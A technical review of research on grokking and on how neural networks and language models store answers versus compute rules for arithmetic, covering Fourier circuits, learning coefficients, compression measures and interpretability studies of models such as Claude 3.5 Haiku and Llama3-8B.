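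Changing the output scale lengthens or removes the delay while the starting norm stays the same. Comparing the two circuits' norms doesn't predict this, so the result counts against that explanation. The experiments on starting weights may be compatible, though they seem to conflict. Truong and colleagues found that starting with a lower norm didn't speed up grokking, whereas Lyu and colleagues made the starting weights larger than usual, by up to a hundredfold. Both results would follow if the usual starting weights were already small enough that memorising, and not the starting point, set the norm that weight decay then had to reduce.

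The effect of weight decay on the timing of generalisation doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Lyu and colleagues' formula and a simple account in which the norm has to shrink to a certain level both give a delay proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. Kataria measured a weaker dependence, with the time to generalise falling as λ^−0.64, but used AdamW, to which neither calculation strictly applies.

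The kernel explanation also doesn't fully account for grokking under AdamW. When Kumar and colleagues compared the modulo-113 transformer with its linear approximation, the two diverged early in training, yet the transformer still grokked. They conclude that leaving the kernel regime late is enough to cause grokking but isn't the only possible cause.

In Song and Ye's experiments, grokking appeared as the transformers grew, and the larger transformers generalised sooner than the smaller ones. With the usual ways of setting the starting weights, a wider network stays closer to the kernel regime, so it should learn features more slowly. That would explain the first result but conflicts with the second.

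## What is found inside trained networks

The parameter-count argument assumes that a network first stores its training answers and later computes the rule instead. Accuracy curves and weight norms are only indirect evidence for this, because other changes could produce the same curves. Researchers have therefore examined the weights themselves, where they can identify the rule in detail. The stored answers are harder to isolate, and they seem to overlap with the rule from early in training.

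### The rule in the modulo-113 transformer

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their main transformer adds modulo 113. They began with the embeddings and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Random embeddings would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embeddings contained significant amounts of only six, and the later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

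The middle of the network turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. Most hidden units do something close to this. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sine and cosine of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in output. The output layers then combine the waves much as the hand-built sine network does, and five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the logits.

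The network's last step, the map from hidden units to logits, has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. Once the five frequencies are known, ten lists of 512 numbers, one for each sine and cosine, are enough to reproduce this map with an error of less than 0.55% of its norm. That is 5,120 numbers in total, even though the network spreads the rule over most of its hidden units.

A regular pattern in the weights might not affect the network's answers. To check, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss again.

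| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions that lead to the logits | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions raised the network's loss above 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the rule lowered the loss, so the rest of the finished network was interfering slightly.

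### Three phases of training

Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how much the network relied on them earlier in training. The restricted loss uses only the part of the logits that comes from the five frequencies, so it is low when the rule works on its own. The excluded loss removes that part and is computed on the training pairs, so it is low when stored answers are enough to fit them.

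| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the second phase, training and test loss barely change, but the excluded loss rises, so the network depends increasingly on the five frequencies to fit pairs it had already fitted without them. The rule gradually replaces the stored answers over about 8,000 epochs. The squared weight norm falls during this phase and drops sharply in the next, which is consistent with weight decay driving both phases.

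Test accuracy can stay low during this process because the stored answers still add to the logits. On an unseen pair, they don't help and can give a wrong answer the highest logit. A gradual shift from the stored answers to the rule can therefore produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. In this network, the jump came during cleanup, after the rule had formed.

The two measures depend on the final frequencies, so nobody can calculate them until the network has finished learning, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. The measures also count everything outside the five frequencies as memorising, though some of it could be an early version of the rule at a frequency the network later stopped using. Nanda and colleagues did not identify weights that store particular answers.

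### Tables with wrong answers

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with 500 squaring units on addition modulo 97. To separate memorising from generalising more clearly, they replaced a share of the training answers with random ones, which no rule could predict. In their main example, the training set was half of the table, about 4,700 pairs, and 35% of its answers were random.

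The network trained without weight decay got nearly all of the training set and the test pairs right. It must have been both computing the rule and storing answers, because a network that only computed the rule would get about 65% of this training set right, and one that only stored answers would fail on the test pairs.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the hidden units responsible. They scored each unit by how periodic its weights were, using a measure from physics called the inverse participation ratio:

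$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |x_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |x_k|^2\right)^2}$$

Here x_k is the amount of frequency k in a list of weights. The ratio is 1 if only one frequency is present and 1/p if all p frequencies contribute equally. Each unit's score is the average of this ratio over its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights. The scores formed two groups, one high and one low.

The researchers removed units one at a time to test what each group did. When they removed the least periodic units first, the network steadily stopped reproducing the random answers but still got the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs right. Training accuracy settled at around 65%. When they removed the most periodic units first, the network still reproduced the random answers but no longer got the others right.

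The second result suggests that the network had stored mainly the exceptions and relied on the rule for everything else. If it had memorised the whole training set, the correct training answers should have survived the loss of the periodic units, as the random ones did. On this reading, the number of answers to store is the number of exceptions, which grows as p² only if the exceptions make up a fixed share of the table.

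#### Dropping the exceptions

Weight decay made the network forget the random answers. At a strength of 5, it kept only some of them. At 15, it kept none and gave the correct sums for those pairs instead, so its training accuracy was only about 65% while its test accuracy was 100%. At 20, it generalised and then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero.

With regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both sets and only later stopped fitting the exceptions, at which point its training accuracy fell suddenly. Almost no low-scoring units were left by the end. Dropout had a similar effect. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, the memorising units remained, but the network learned to turn down their output.

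This fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency account. Dropping an exception lowers the total loss once the penalty on the extra weight needed to memorise it exceeds the gain from fitting that one pair.

These networks needed memorising units because some of their training answers were random. They are therefore weaker evidence about clean tables, where a separate group of memorising units might never form. On a clean table, Doshi and colleagues found that the scores as a whole rose as the network generalised, so units that had not been periodic became periodic.

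#### When the exceptions matter

Ignoring an exception is useful if the exception is an error, but not if it is a fact. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a task in which a network has to learn a rule and also remember exceptions. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the rule's label is the sign of one weighted sum of them. A share ε of the training examples have random labels instead, and these are the facts the network has to remember.

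During training, the facts are indistinguishable from errors because nothing marks which labels are random. They differ in how they are scored. One score measures how often the network applies the rule correctly to new inputs, and the other measures how often it recalls the facts it was trained on.

Farné and colleagues calculate how well models with fixed features memorise the facts and learn the rule, in the limit of many inputs and many examples. With enough spare capacity, the models can do both. But learning the rule as well as possible often requires some regularisation, which prevents the model from memorising some of the facts. In kernel methods trained with squared loss, many kernels reach the best possible score on the rule, but far fewer do so while memorising every fact. In experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off.

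A network can benefit from both memorising and generalising when some answers are exceptions to the rule. On a clean operation table, the two compete because the rule makes the stored answers unnecessary.

### Traces of the rule before generalisation

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for the rule in networks that could not yet use it. The networks had one layer of 256 ReLU units and trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Some of them trained on data in which between 5% and 30% of the answers were wrong.

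In the networks that generalised, the input weights of most units were close to square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value. Each of these units used the same frequency for both inputs and for its output. The phases, which measure how far each wave is shifted, also followed the relation that aligns the waves in Gromov's solution:

$$\phi_{\text{out}} = \phi_a + \phi_b$$

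The relation held in the most periodic units even when wrong training answers had kept the network from generalising.

Swaroop then used these waves to build new networks. The procedure keeps only the dominant frequency and the three phases from each trained unit. It puts perfect square waves in the input weights and perfect cosines in the output weights, all of the same height. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs over 15 random seeds.

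| Trained network | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| No wrong answers, on reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong answers, on reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong answers, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The most striking jump, from 0.40% to 95.8%, is in networks at the end of a long training run on data with many wrong answers. The second row matters more for grokking. These networks had just memorised a clean training set and got almost no unseen pairs right, yet a network rebuilt using their frequencies and phases got 85.2% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has.

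#### How much the rebuilding adds

When Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1%, the same as guessing, so the procedure doesn't produce the result by itself. The procedure also worked on early networks with three other types of hidden unit. It failed with a fourth, tanh, even after the network had generalised. In tanh networks the phase relation often holds only up to half a turn, so a failed rebuild doesn't prove that a network has no hidden structure.

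However, most of the solution comes from the rebuilding. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random input phases and output phases that obeyed the relation, and with 256 units these networks got 98.5% of the pairs right. The trained network therefore has to provide little more than the match between phases, and the procedure strengthens this match by giving every unit equal weight. When Swaroop kept the heights and offsets of the trained waves, the networks rebuilt from early checkpoints got only 37% to 63% of the pairs right.

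The result is good evidence that the early weights contain parts of the rule, but it does not show that the early network was close to using them. It is therefore compatible with the memorisation phase that Nanda and colleagues found. They measured whether the rule contributed to the network's answers, while Swaroop measured whether parts of the rule could be recovered from the weights. The two studies also used different kinds of network.

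Even so, the early networks differ from a pure lookup table. In the hand-built lookup network, each hidden unit responds to one pair, and nothing in the weights would help to build the rule. The early networks also fail on unseen pairs, but their weights already have some of the rule's structure. The long delay may therefore come mostly from strengthening the rule until it outweighs the stored answers, and less from finding it.

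This resembles the toy simulation of Varma and colleagues, in which both circuits exist from the start and training changes only their strengths. It also means that when a network has just memorised a real table, some of its weight norm may already belong to the circuit that computes the rule.

### Counting only the weights that matter

A network's parameter count doesn't change when it switches from one solution to another, so researchers have looked for a count that does. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how many independent ways there are to change the weights that would affect the loss. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. The volume of this region shrinks as ε gets smaller, and apart from logarithmic factors it follows

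$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If the loss depends on a single weight as w², it stays below ε when that weight is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. Each further weight with an independent effect adds another ½. But if the loss depends only on the product of two non-zero weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the loss unchanged, and the pair adds only ½. Twice λ is therefore a parameter count that leaves out redundancy.

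The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistical models whose weights are partly redundant. The theory is about Bayesian learning, which considers all possible settings of the weights and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. With n examples, such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where L is the average loss. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient wins. This does not prove that ordinary training makes the same choice.

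#### What the formulas say

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a solution with a high coefficient to one with a low coefficient. The paper derives formulas for two-layer networks with K squaring units. For memorising, it assumes the hidden units stay fixed and only the output weights are free to fit the answers. For generalising, it counts all the weights except one per unit, which is redundant because doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged.

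The paper's main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, for which the formulas give these values:

| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The generalising solution has the larger coefficient, but the paper's explanation requires it to have the smaller one. The order is reversed mainly because the first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, while the second counts them.

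Cullen and colleagues point out that the second formula gives a smaller value if the solution uses fewer distinct hidden units than the network has. At this size, the rule's coefficient would fall below the top of the memorising range only if the rule used at most 343 of the 1,024 units, and below the bottom only if it used at most 35. A compact rule could meet both limits. A hand-built squaring network needs eight units per frequency, so four frequencies would take 32 units, with a coefficient of about 2,528.

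The trained networks don't seem to be that compact. Their final coefficient rose in proportion to their width, which Cullen and colleagues take as a sign that a wide network is not just a small one with spare units. The researchers' formulas therefore don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler, and the case for that claim depends on measurements.

#### What the measurements show

Researchers estimate the coefficient by adding noise that moves the weights around their trained values and recording the average rise in loss. Cullen and colleagues did this throughout training for networks with 100 different seeds. After the networks had fitted the training set, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved. The estimate uses only training pairs, so researchers can detect the change without test data.

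They also tracked a standard measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Both measures peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. Once accuracy had levelled off, the coefficient kept falling while the curvature started to rise. Fewer weight changes now affected the loss, but the loss had become more sensitive to those that did.

The sizes of these estimates mean little, because changing the settings of the noise procedure altered the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. Only comparisons under identical settings are informative, and the results can't be checked against the values in the table.

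The coefficient also does not predict well when a network will grok. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), 168 of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53 grokked. The change in nL + λ log n was related in the expected direction to the time they took to grok, but it explained little of the variation.

But Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a wave-fitting task, in which a wide network that memorised had a smaller coefficient than a simple model that generalised. This happened because the wide network had so much redundancy. So a low coefficient doesn't always identify the generalising solution when the two models have different designs.

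The most relevant question for the parameter-count argument is how the coefficient grows with p. Lakkapragada reports that Panickssery and Vaintrob found in 2023 that it grows linearly in networks that generalise. This matches the argument's prediction for the rule, but the total number of weights in a two-layer network of fixed width also grows linearly with p. A stronger test would also measure networks trained on random answers and check whether their coefficient grows as p².

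### A claimed fall from p² to p

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) claim that grokking is a fall in complexity from order p² to order p. They derive these figures from a simplified model they designed for the purpose, not from a trained neural network.

The model receives its two inputs u and v already converted to waves, and has one weight for each pairing of a frequency from u with a frequency from v:

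$$h(u,v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} W_{kl}\, e^{2\pi i k u/p}\, e^{2\pi i l v/p}$$

This gives a p by p grid of weights. A function that depends only on u + v modulo p needs only the diagonal of the grid, where k = l, because the product of the two waves is then a wave in u + v. That step is a mathematical identity, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the memorising solution fills the whole grid. They use half the number of non-zero weights as a stand-in for the learning coefficient. This gives p²/2 for memorising and p/2 for generalising, or about 4,705 and 49 for p = 97.

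The other steps are weaker. A model of this kind can fit n training answers with n non-zero weights, so memorising doesn't have to fill the grid, although n grows as p² at a fixed training fraction. Half the number of non-zero weights is only an upper limit on the true coefficient under conditions that neural networks usually don't meet. The model is also given its waves, whereas a real network has to learn an embedding for every symbol.

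The switch between the two solutions comes from a penalty on non-zero weights that Zhang and colleagues built into the model. They compare these two totals, where β is the strength of the penalty and ε is the rule's remaining error:

$$F_{\text{mem}} \approx \beta p^2 \ln n, \qquad F_{\text{gen}} \approx n\varepsilon + \beta p \ln n$$

According to their explanation, the error term dominates when n is small and the logarithmic terms dominate as n grows. But n grows faster than ln n, so for any fixed error the opposite happens, and memorising has the lower total when n is large. The rule can have the lower total at large n only if its error shrinks towards zero. Their cut-off for removing small weights has a similar problem. It is proportional to √(ln n / n), so it falls as n grows, but their explanation only works if it rises.

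Zhang and colleagues describe the model as a source of hypotheses and say they haven't proved that the same mechanism operates in transformers. They also limit their claim about the diagonal pattern mainly to addition and subtraction. The derivation restates the difference between p² and p in terms of waves, but it doesn't show that trained networks go from p² to p.

### Compressing the weights

The same paper also measures trained transformers directly, using the idea that a simpler object has a shorter description. The shortest possible description is impossible to compute in general, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it with the block decomposition method. They round each weight to one of four levels and cut the weight matrices into 4 by 4 blocks. The total is

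$$\sum_b \big(C(b) + \log_2 n_b\big)$$

where the sum runs over the different blocks, C(b) is an estimate of how complex block b is, and n_b is how often it occurs. A block that appears a thousand times costs only about ten bits more than one that appears once, so repeated patterns give a low total.

In 48-layer transformers trained on half of the operation table modulo 97, the total was high while the networks memorised and fell steeply as they generalised. The same pattern appeared in a two-layer transformer and in several other measures, including some based on the number of independent directions in the weight matrices.

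Two controls make the result more convincing. Networks trained on random labels kept a high total, so fitting the training set isn't enough to lower it. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the weights of a network that had generalised, the total rose back almost to its starting level. Shuffling keeps every weight the same size, so the fall reflects how the weights are arranged, not just weight decay making them smaller.

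The transformers also no longer relied on many of their middle layers. Skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on a network that had generalised, while skipping those in earlier or later layers made accuracy collapse. The task no longer depended on a large share of the network's parameters.

These measurements support the idea that the generalising solution is simpler, in a sense that doesn't depend on the weight norm. They don't test how the difference grows with p, because every transformer used the same modulus.

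## Language models, in-context learning and stored facts

The networks in the earlier experiments had to learn only a single table. A language model learns to continue text of every kind, and sums are a tiny part of that text. Its billions of weights also give it room to store many sums outright.

How many sums a language model could store depends on how many digits the numbers have. The numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 pairs with 199 possible sums, so the full table contains 10,000 × log₂ 199, or about 76,400 bits. Storing it would take about 21,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100.

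| Digits in each number | Pairs | Parameters needed for the full table |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| up to 3 | 1 million | 3 million |
| up to 4 | 100 million | 400 million |
| up to 5 | 10 billion | 49 billion |

A model with 8 billion parameters could store the sum of every pair of four-digit numbers in about 5% of its weights. A lookup table for addition becomes too large for the model only at five digits. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why a language model would learn a rule for two-digit sums.

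### A small table inside a larger sum

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its feed-forward layers with a stand-in made of features, patterns of activity that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. They then changed some of these features in the real model to check their effects.

The model computes the sum along parallel paths. One path deals only with last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, for example by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Together, the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

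The last-digit path is a lookup table with 10 × 10 entries. It contains about 332 bits, 230 times fewer than the full table. The table for the estimate can also be small, because the estimate only has to be right to within a few units. Suppose a network sorts the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five neighbours and adds the middle values of the two groups. The result is off by at most 4, which leaves nine candidates, and the last digit identifies the right one because all nine end differently. The table of groups has 400 entries, so 500 entries in total can replace the full table's 10,000. The ranges in Claude 3.5 Haiku are less regular than this, and some are wider than others.

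When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, so this description of the mechanism is incomplete.

A network would need such a table even when it computes a rule, because a hidden unit that receives the two numbers as separate inputs cannot respond only when the sum is 5. Suppose such a unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The unit adds up its inputs, and 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together use the same four inputs, so it must also be active for at least one of those sums. Units for particular pairs of digits, like those in the hand-built lookup network, let the network detect the sum.

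The model also reuses this table outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, it can work out the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The same 6 + 9 feature is active there, and replacing it with the 9 + 9 feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to one particular sum would be much less useful, because it would apply only to those two numbers.

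### Partial rules and waves

Other models combine many more partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B and three other language models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 hidden units in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough to produce correct answers. That is 3,200 units for each operation, and simple rules described 91% of them. Some units respond when the first number is even, and others when the result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, several such units each slightly raise the model's score for the answer 158.

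To test whether the model depends on these rules, they switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more of these units on average than those it got right, so its errors don't come from having too few applicable rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer a slightly weaker boost.

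Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither an algorithm nor memorisation. Counting units supports the claim that the models aren't memorising. Llama3-8B represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and about 500,000 pairs have a sum within that range. A lookup network with one unit per pair would need nearly 160 times as many units as the model uses for addition.

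They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules built up gradually, and switching them off lowered accuracy at every stage. This differs from grokking, but the first checkpoint they analysed was at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed a short period of memorising before that.

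Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Nine values describe most of what these models use to represent a number a when adding:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

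The first value grows steadily with a, while the others move around circles, so together they trace a kind of helix. The small transformers trained on modular addition used various frequencies, but these periods follow decimal notation. A period of 10 captures the last digit, and a period of 2 captures whether the number is odd or even.

To test the description, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number. Inserting the true state for the right number raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-value helix description raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as whole-number division, so it probably doesn't capture the whole representation.

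In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities like the one for cos(A + B) to combine the angles, but they couldn't isolate that step.

The two accounts overlap, and both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A hidden unit that takes a wave of period 10 as input and is active only near the wave's peak would look like a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the method they describe may be one of several working together, and Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as part of a larger mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as an open problem.

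Neither account suggests that the models have too few parameters for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 of GPT-J's hidden units were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Each unit has 4,096 input weights and as many output weights, for a total of about 37.6 million, or 1,800 times what the full table should need. GPT-J probably uses those weights for other kinds of text as well, so the total doesn't measure what addition alone requires. But it is no evidence that training found the way to add that uses the fewest weights.

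Later work suggests that the waves are widespread. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports them across different language models, but finds that when models learn addition from scratch, whether the waves appear depends on the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed the waves.

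### Months, weekdays and hours

Some operation tables are so small that a language model could memorise them with very few parameters. Counting forward by up to 12 months from any month gives a table of 144 entries. The equivalent tables for weekdays and hours of the day have 49 and 576 entries.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores such tables. The model handles "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it adds modulo 12. When the researchers moved the relevant part of its internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these transfers produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

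The same 28 hidden units, about 0.2% of their layer, compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, and most errors came when the count passed December. Even when it named the wrong month, its internal state often contained the right sum.

This method can need fewer parameters, but only when all the tasks are counted together. The model already has a way to add, so months require just one more table, which maps the 23 possible sums to the 12 months and has 23 entries instead of 144. Comparing a month table with a separate month rule would miss this saving. The experiments don't show whether the saving is why training produced the shared method.

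All these detailed analyses are of models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may add differently.

### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In simplified experiments, a model trains on a fixed set of D tasks of the same kind. It can either memorise these tasks and identify which one the prompt comes from, or learn a method that works for any task of that kind. A memorising model has to store all D tasks, so D corresponds to the size of the lookup table.

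*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained from scratch in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the model sees a series of random draws from one urn and predicts the next colour. In the second, the model infers a linear formula from noisy examples. In the third, it labels a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt.

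For the urns, a memorising predictor uses a list of the D urns from training. After each draw, it updates how likely each urn is and averages their mixes accordingly. A generalising predictor treats every possible mix as equally likely at the start. With eight colours, its probability for colour c after n draws is

$$\frac{n_c + 1}{n + 8}$$

where n_c is how often c has come up. If four of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of 5/18, or 28%. The memorising predictor needs eight proportions for every urn, so its storage grows in step with D. The formula of the generalising predictor stays the same.

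Wurgaft and colleagues describe a transformer's output as a weighted average of these two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

where N is the amount of training, L is each predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its complexity. To estimate K, they compress the code and data needed to run each predictor and take the smallest file size. The first term rewards the better fit, and its influence grows with training. The second penalises the longer description.

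Only α, β and γ were fitted to the transformers' predictions, using 11 training runs in each case. The formula predicted the outputs very closely, including in conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 sets of experiments with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes, it explained an average of 97% of the variation for linear formulas. It matched 92% of the outputs in the labelling task, and the average rank correlation for urns was 0.97.

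The order is often the reverse of grokking. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformer generalises first and later switches to memorising. Memorising has a lasting advantage because new training sequences keep coming from the same D tasks, so having memorised those tasks improves predictions. But on an operation table, both memorising and learning the rule can fit the training answers perfectly, so the formula's first term is close to zero and the formula favours the rule throughout. The formula therefore can't explain why networks memorise a table first.

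Setting η to zero gives the time at which the switch to memorising should occur:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and shrink its advantage in loss. The switch should therefore come later, and the delay should grow faster than D. The urn experiments showed this pattern, though the last two observed switches deviated from the predicted curve. If the two predictors become almost identical in loss, the switch may never come.

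This is good evidence for a trade-off between fit and complexity, but weaker evidence for the parameter-count argument. The exponent β, which determines how steeply the penalty rises with D, is fitted, so the results don't show that the storage a transformer needs rises in proportion to D. Wurgaft and colleagues see the simple link between file size and complexity inside a transformer as a crucial limitation. In their experiments, wider networks memorised more and the fitted β fell as width increased, so extra parameters weakened the penalty on complexity rather than lifting a fixed limit.

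### Facts with no rule behind them

On an operation table, the rule is both more structured and more compact than the list of answers. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) separate these two properties in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They train networks to memorise the connections of a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Given one node, the network has to output a neighbour.

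A network can store the edges as a lookup table. Each node u gets an arbitrary embedding Φ(u), and a separate weight matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The logit for v as a neighbour of u is then

$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v)$$

Alternatively, the network can give connected nodes embeddings that point in similar directions. In the simplest case, the logit is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the network needs no separate table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. The embeddings also reflect how far apart two nodes are, even if no training example contains both.

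The main graph is a star, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central node. After learning the edges, the network has to name the first node on the path to a given endpoint. If it stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace back from the endpoint one edge at a time, for up to ten steps. Training offers no help with the intermediate steps, so this should be extremely hard to learn. Yet transformers trained on the answers for 75% of the paths got up to 100% right on the others, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They could do this because their embeddings placed each endpoint closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths.

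The questions about paths didn't cause this arrangement. It also appeared in networks that learned only the individual edges.

#### Why the count gives no answer

The two methods need nearly the same amount of storage here. An operation table has far more entries than symbols, but a star with 50,000 nodes has 49,999 edges, or about one per node, so a list of edges is no longer than a list of positions. A network also can't work out a missing edge from the others, because the node names are arbitrary, so it has to store every connection in some form whichever method it uses.

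Noroozizadeh and colleagues give an informal proof that, for sparse graphs such as stars and rings, the lookup table needs at most twice as many bits as the geometric version and has at most twice the weight norm. The two versions are equal on both measures if the input and output embeddings are separate, or if the network stores each edge in only one direction.

A factor of two might still matter, because weight decay can favour a solution with only a slightly smaller norm. But structured embeddings also formed in wide networks without weight decay or dropout. They formed in transformers with separate input and output embeddings too, though often in a zigzag that put neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together.

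Lack of capacity doesn't explain the result either. The embeddings in the large models had about 400 dimensions, and earlier theory suggests that a layer of that width can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations. On small graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the network as before. The network still learned every edge, this time as a lookup table.

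The lookup table is also quicker to learn. On a small star, a wide network learned it in two training steps but took about 100 to learn the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest this may be the simplest known example of grokking. If so, a network can move from stored answers to a structured solution without the large reduction in parameters that the parameter-count argument requires. Ordered embeddings on a modular table therefore aren't enough to show that their smaller size caused them to form.

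They trace part of the effect to how gradient descent treats patterns of different scales. In a network with only an embedding layer, training strengthens the broad patterns of the graph, such as which nodes belong to the same region, and filters out finer detail. This happened even when the embeddings had more dimensions than the graph had nodes, so the network wasn't forced to compress anything. But that network can't form an ordinary lookup table, so the result doesn't explain why networks that can form either one learn the geometric arrangement instead.

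The experiments used artificial graphs and small to medium-sized models, so the finding may not apply to facts in ordinary text. For separate facts, such as the capitals of countries, a lookup table may describe a network's memory well enough. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a different measure of complexity, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, would favour the geometric version.
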